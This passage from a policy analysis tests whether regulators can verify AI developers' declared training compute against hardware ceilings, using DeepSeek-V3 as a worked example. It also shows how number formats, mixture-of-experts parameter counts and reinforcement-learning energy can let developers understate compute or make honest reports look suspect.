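The tests cover models trained between 2019 and 2025, almost all of them in 16-bit arithmetic. A newer training method can change the result, and DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is an example. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The model has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

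DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit format and the rest at higher precision. The H800 has the same peak rates as the H100, and these differ by format, so the ceiling depends on which format the tester assumes.

| Assumed format | Ceiling (FLOPs) | Working range (FLOPs) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 to 5.7 × 10^24 | 35% |
| 8-bit | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | 17% |

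DeepSeek-V3 passes if the tester assumes 16-bit arithmetic and fails if the tester assumes 8-bit, which is closer to what DeepSeek did. Following Erben and colleagues' advice to use the smallest format when formats share a chip would therefore make a disclosure that looks honest seem suspect. This test uses GPU-hours because DeepSeek published no energy figure, but rated energy would give the same positions.

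The number format also affects whether the run could have reached the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It could not have done so in 16-bit arithmetic even at 100% utilisation, but in 8-bit arithmetic 53% utilisation would have been enough.

A dishonest developer could exploit this by not mentioning the format. Suppose the run of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOPs used 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, and the regulator assumed 16-bit. The ceiling would be 2.0 × 10^25, and the false claim of 0.99 × 10^25 would have a position of 50%, well inside the range. The lowest passing claim would be 0.4 × 10^25, a fivefold understatement.

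### Mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and newer chips

Developers of mixture-of-experts models can also understate the number of active parameters. If DeepSeek had claimed 22 billion instead of 37 billion, its claimed FLOP count would have been 40% lower and still passed the 16-bit test. Anyone can check DeepSeek's number because the model's weights are public, but outsiders can't check a closed model's. Counting all 671 billion parameters as active would be easier to catch, as it would have been for GLaM.

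Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the check. Olmo 3's text-generating GPUs drew almost as much power as its pretraining GPUs, but their position was around 1%. If a developer's pretraining has a position of 33% and its text generation 1%, the combined position falls below 20% once generation uses about 40% of the energy, so an honest developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would fail the check.

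A dishonest developer could explain away a low position. In the example, it could report its energy use truthfully and say that half the energy went to generating text, which would lower the expected position to about 25%, matching its false claim. The regulator could not refute this from power readings alone, and few developers disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues found that, among companies with specialised reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

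The official count is also less settled for generated text than for pretraining. The Commission includes the compute a provider uses to generate training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it has to count all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of data that could be reused for other models, but include text generated during reinforcement learning, because it depends on the current state of the model. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of electricity in the same way and report different FLOP totals because they followed different rules.

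Newer chips mostly make the range itself less certain. If positions are generally lower on them, as Google's figures for Ironwood imply, more developers who report honestly would fall below a lower limit of 20%. The documentation form at least makes it harder to mistake a new chip for an older one, because it lists chip time separately for each type.

### Closed models of 2026

None of the leading closed models released in 2026 appears to have a published FLOP count or training-energy figure, so outsiders can't run the check. The Commission may hold both figures for some of these models.

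Outsiders can only estimate the compute of these models indirectly. Epoch AI, for example, plots the benchmark scores of models with known training compute against that compute, then reads off how much compute a new model's scores would imply. This assumes the new model's developer used compute about as efficiently as the others, which is hard to check for a closed model. Erben and colleagues suggest a regulator could make similar comparisons to look for undeclared runs.

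For some closed models, such as GPT-4, Epoch AI relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. It labels these estimates "Speculative", with a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 31 either way. For a speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, the interval would run from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, so the estimate couldn't show whether a model was above the EU's threshold or California's.
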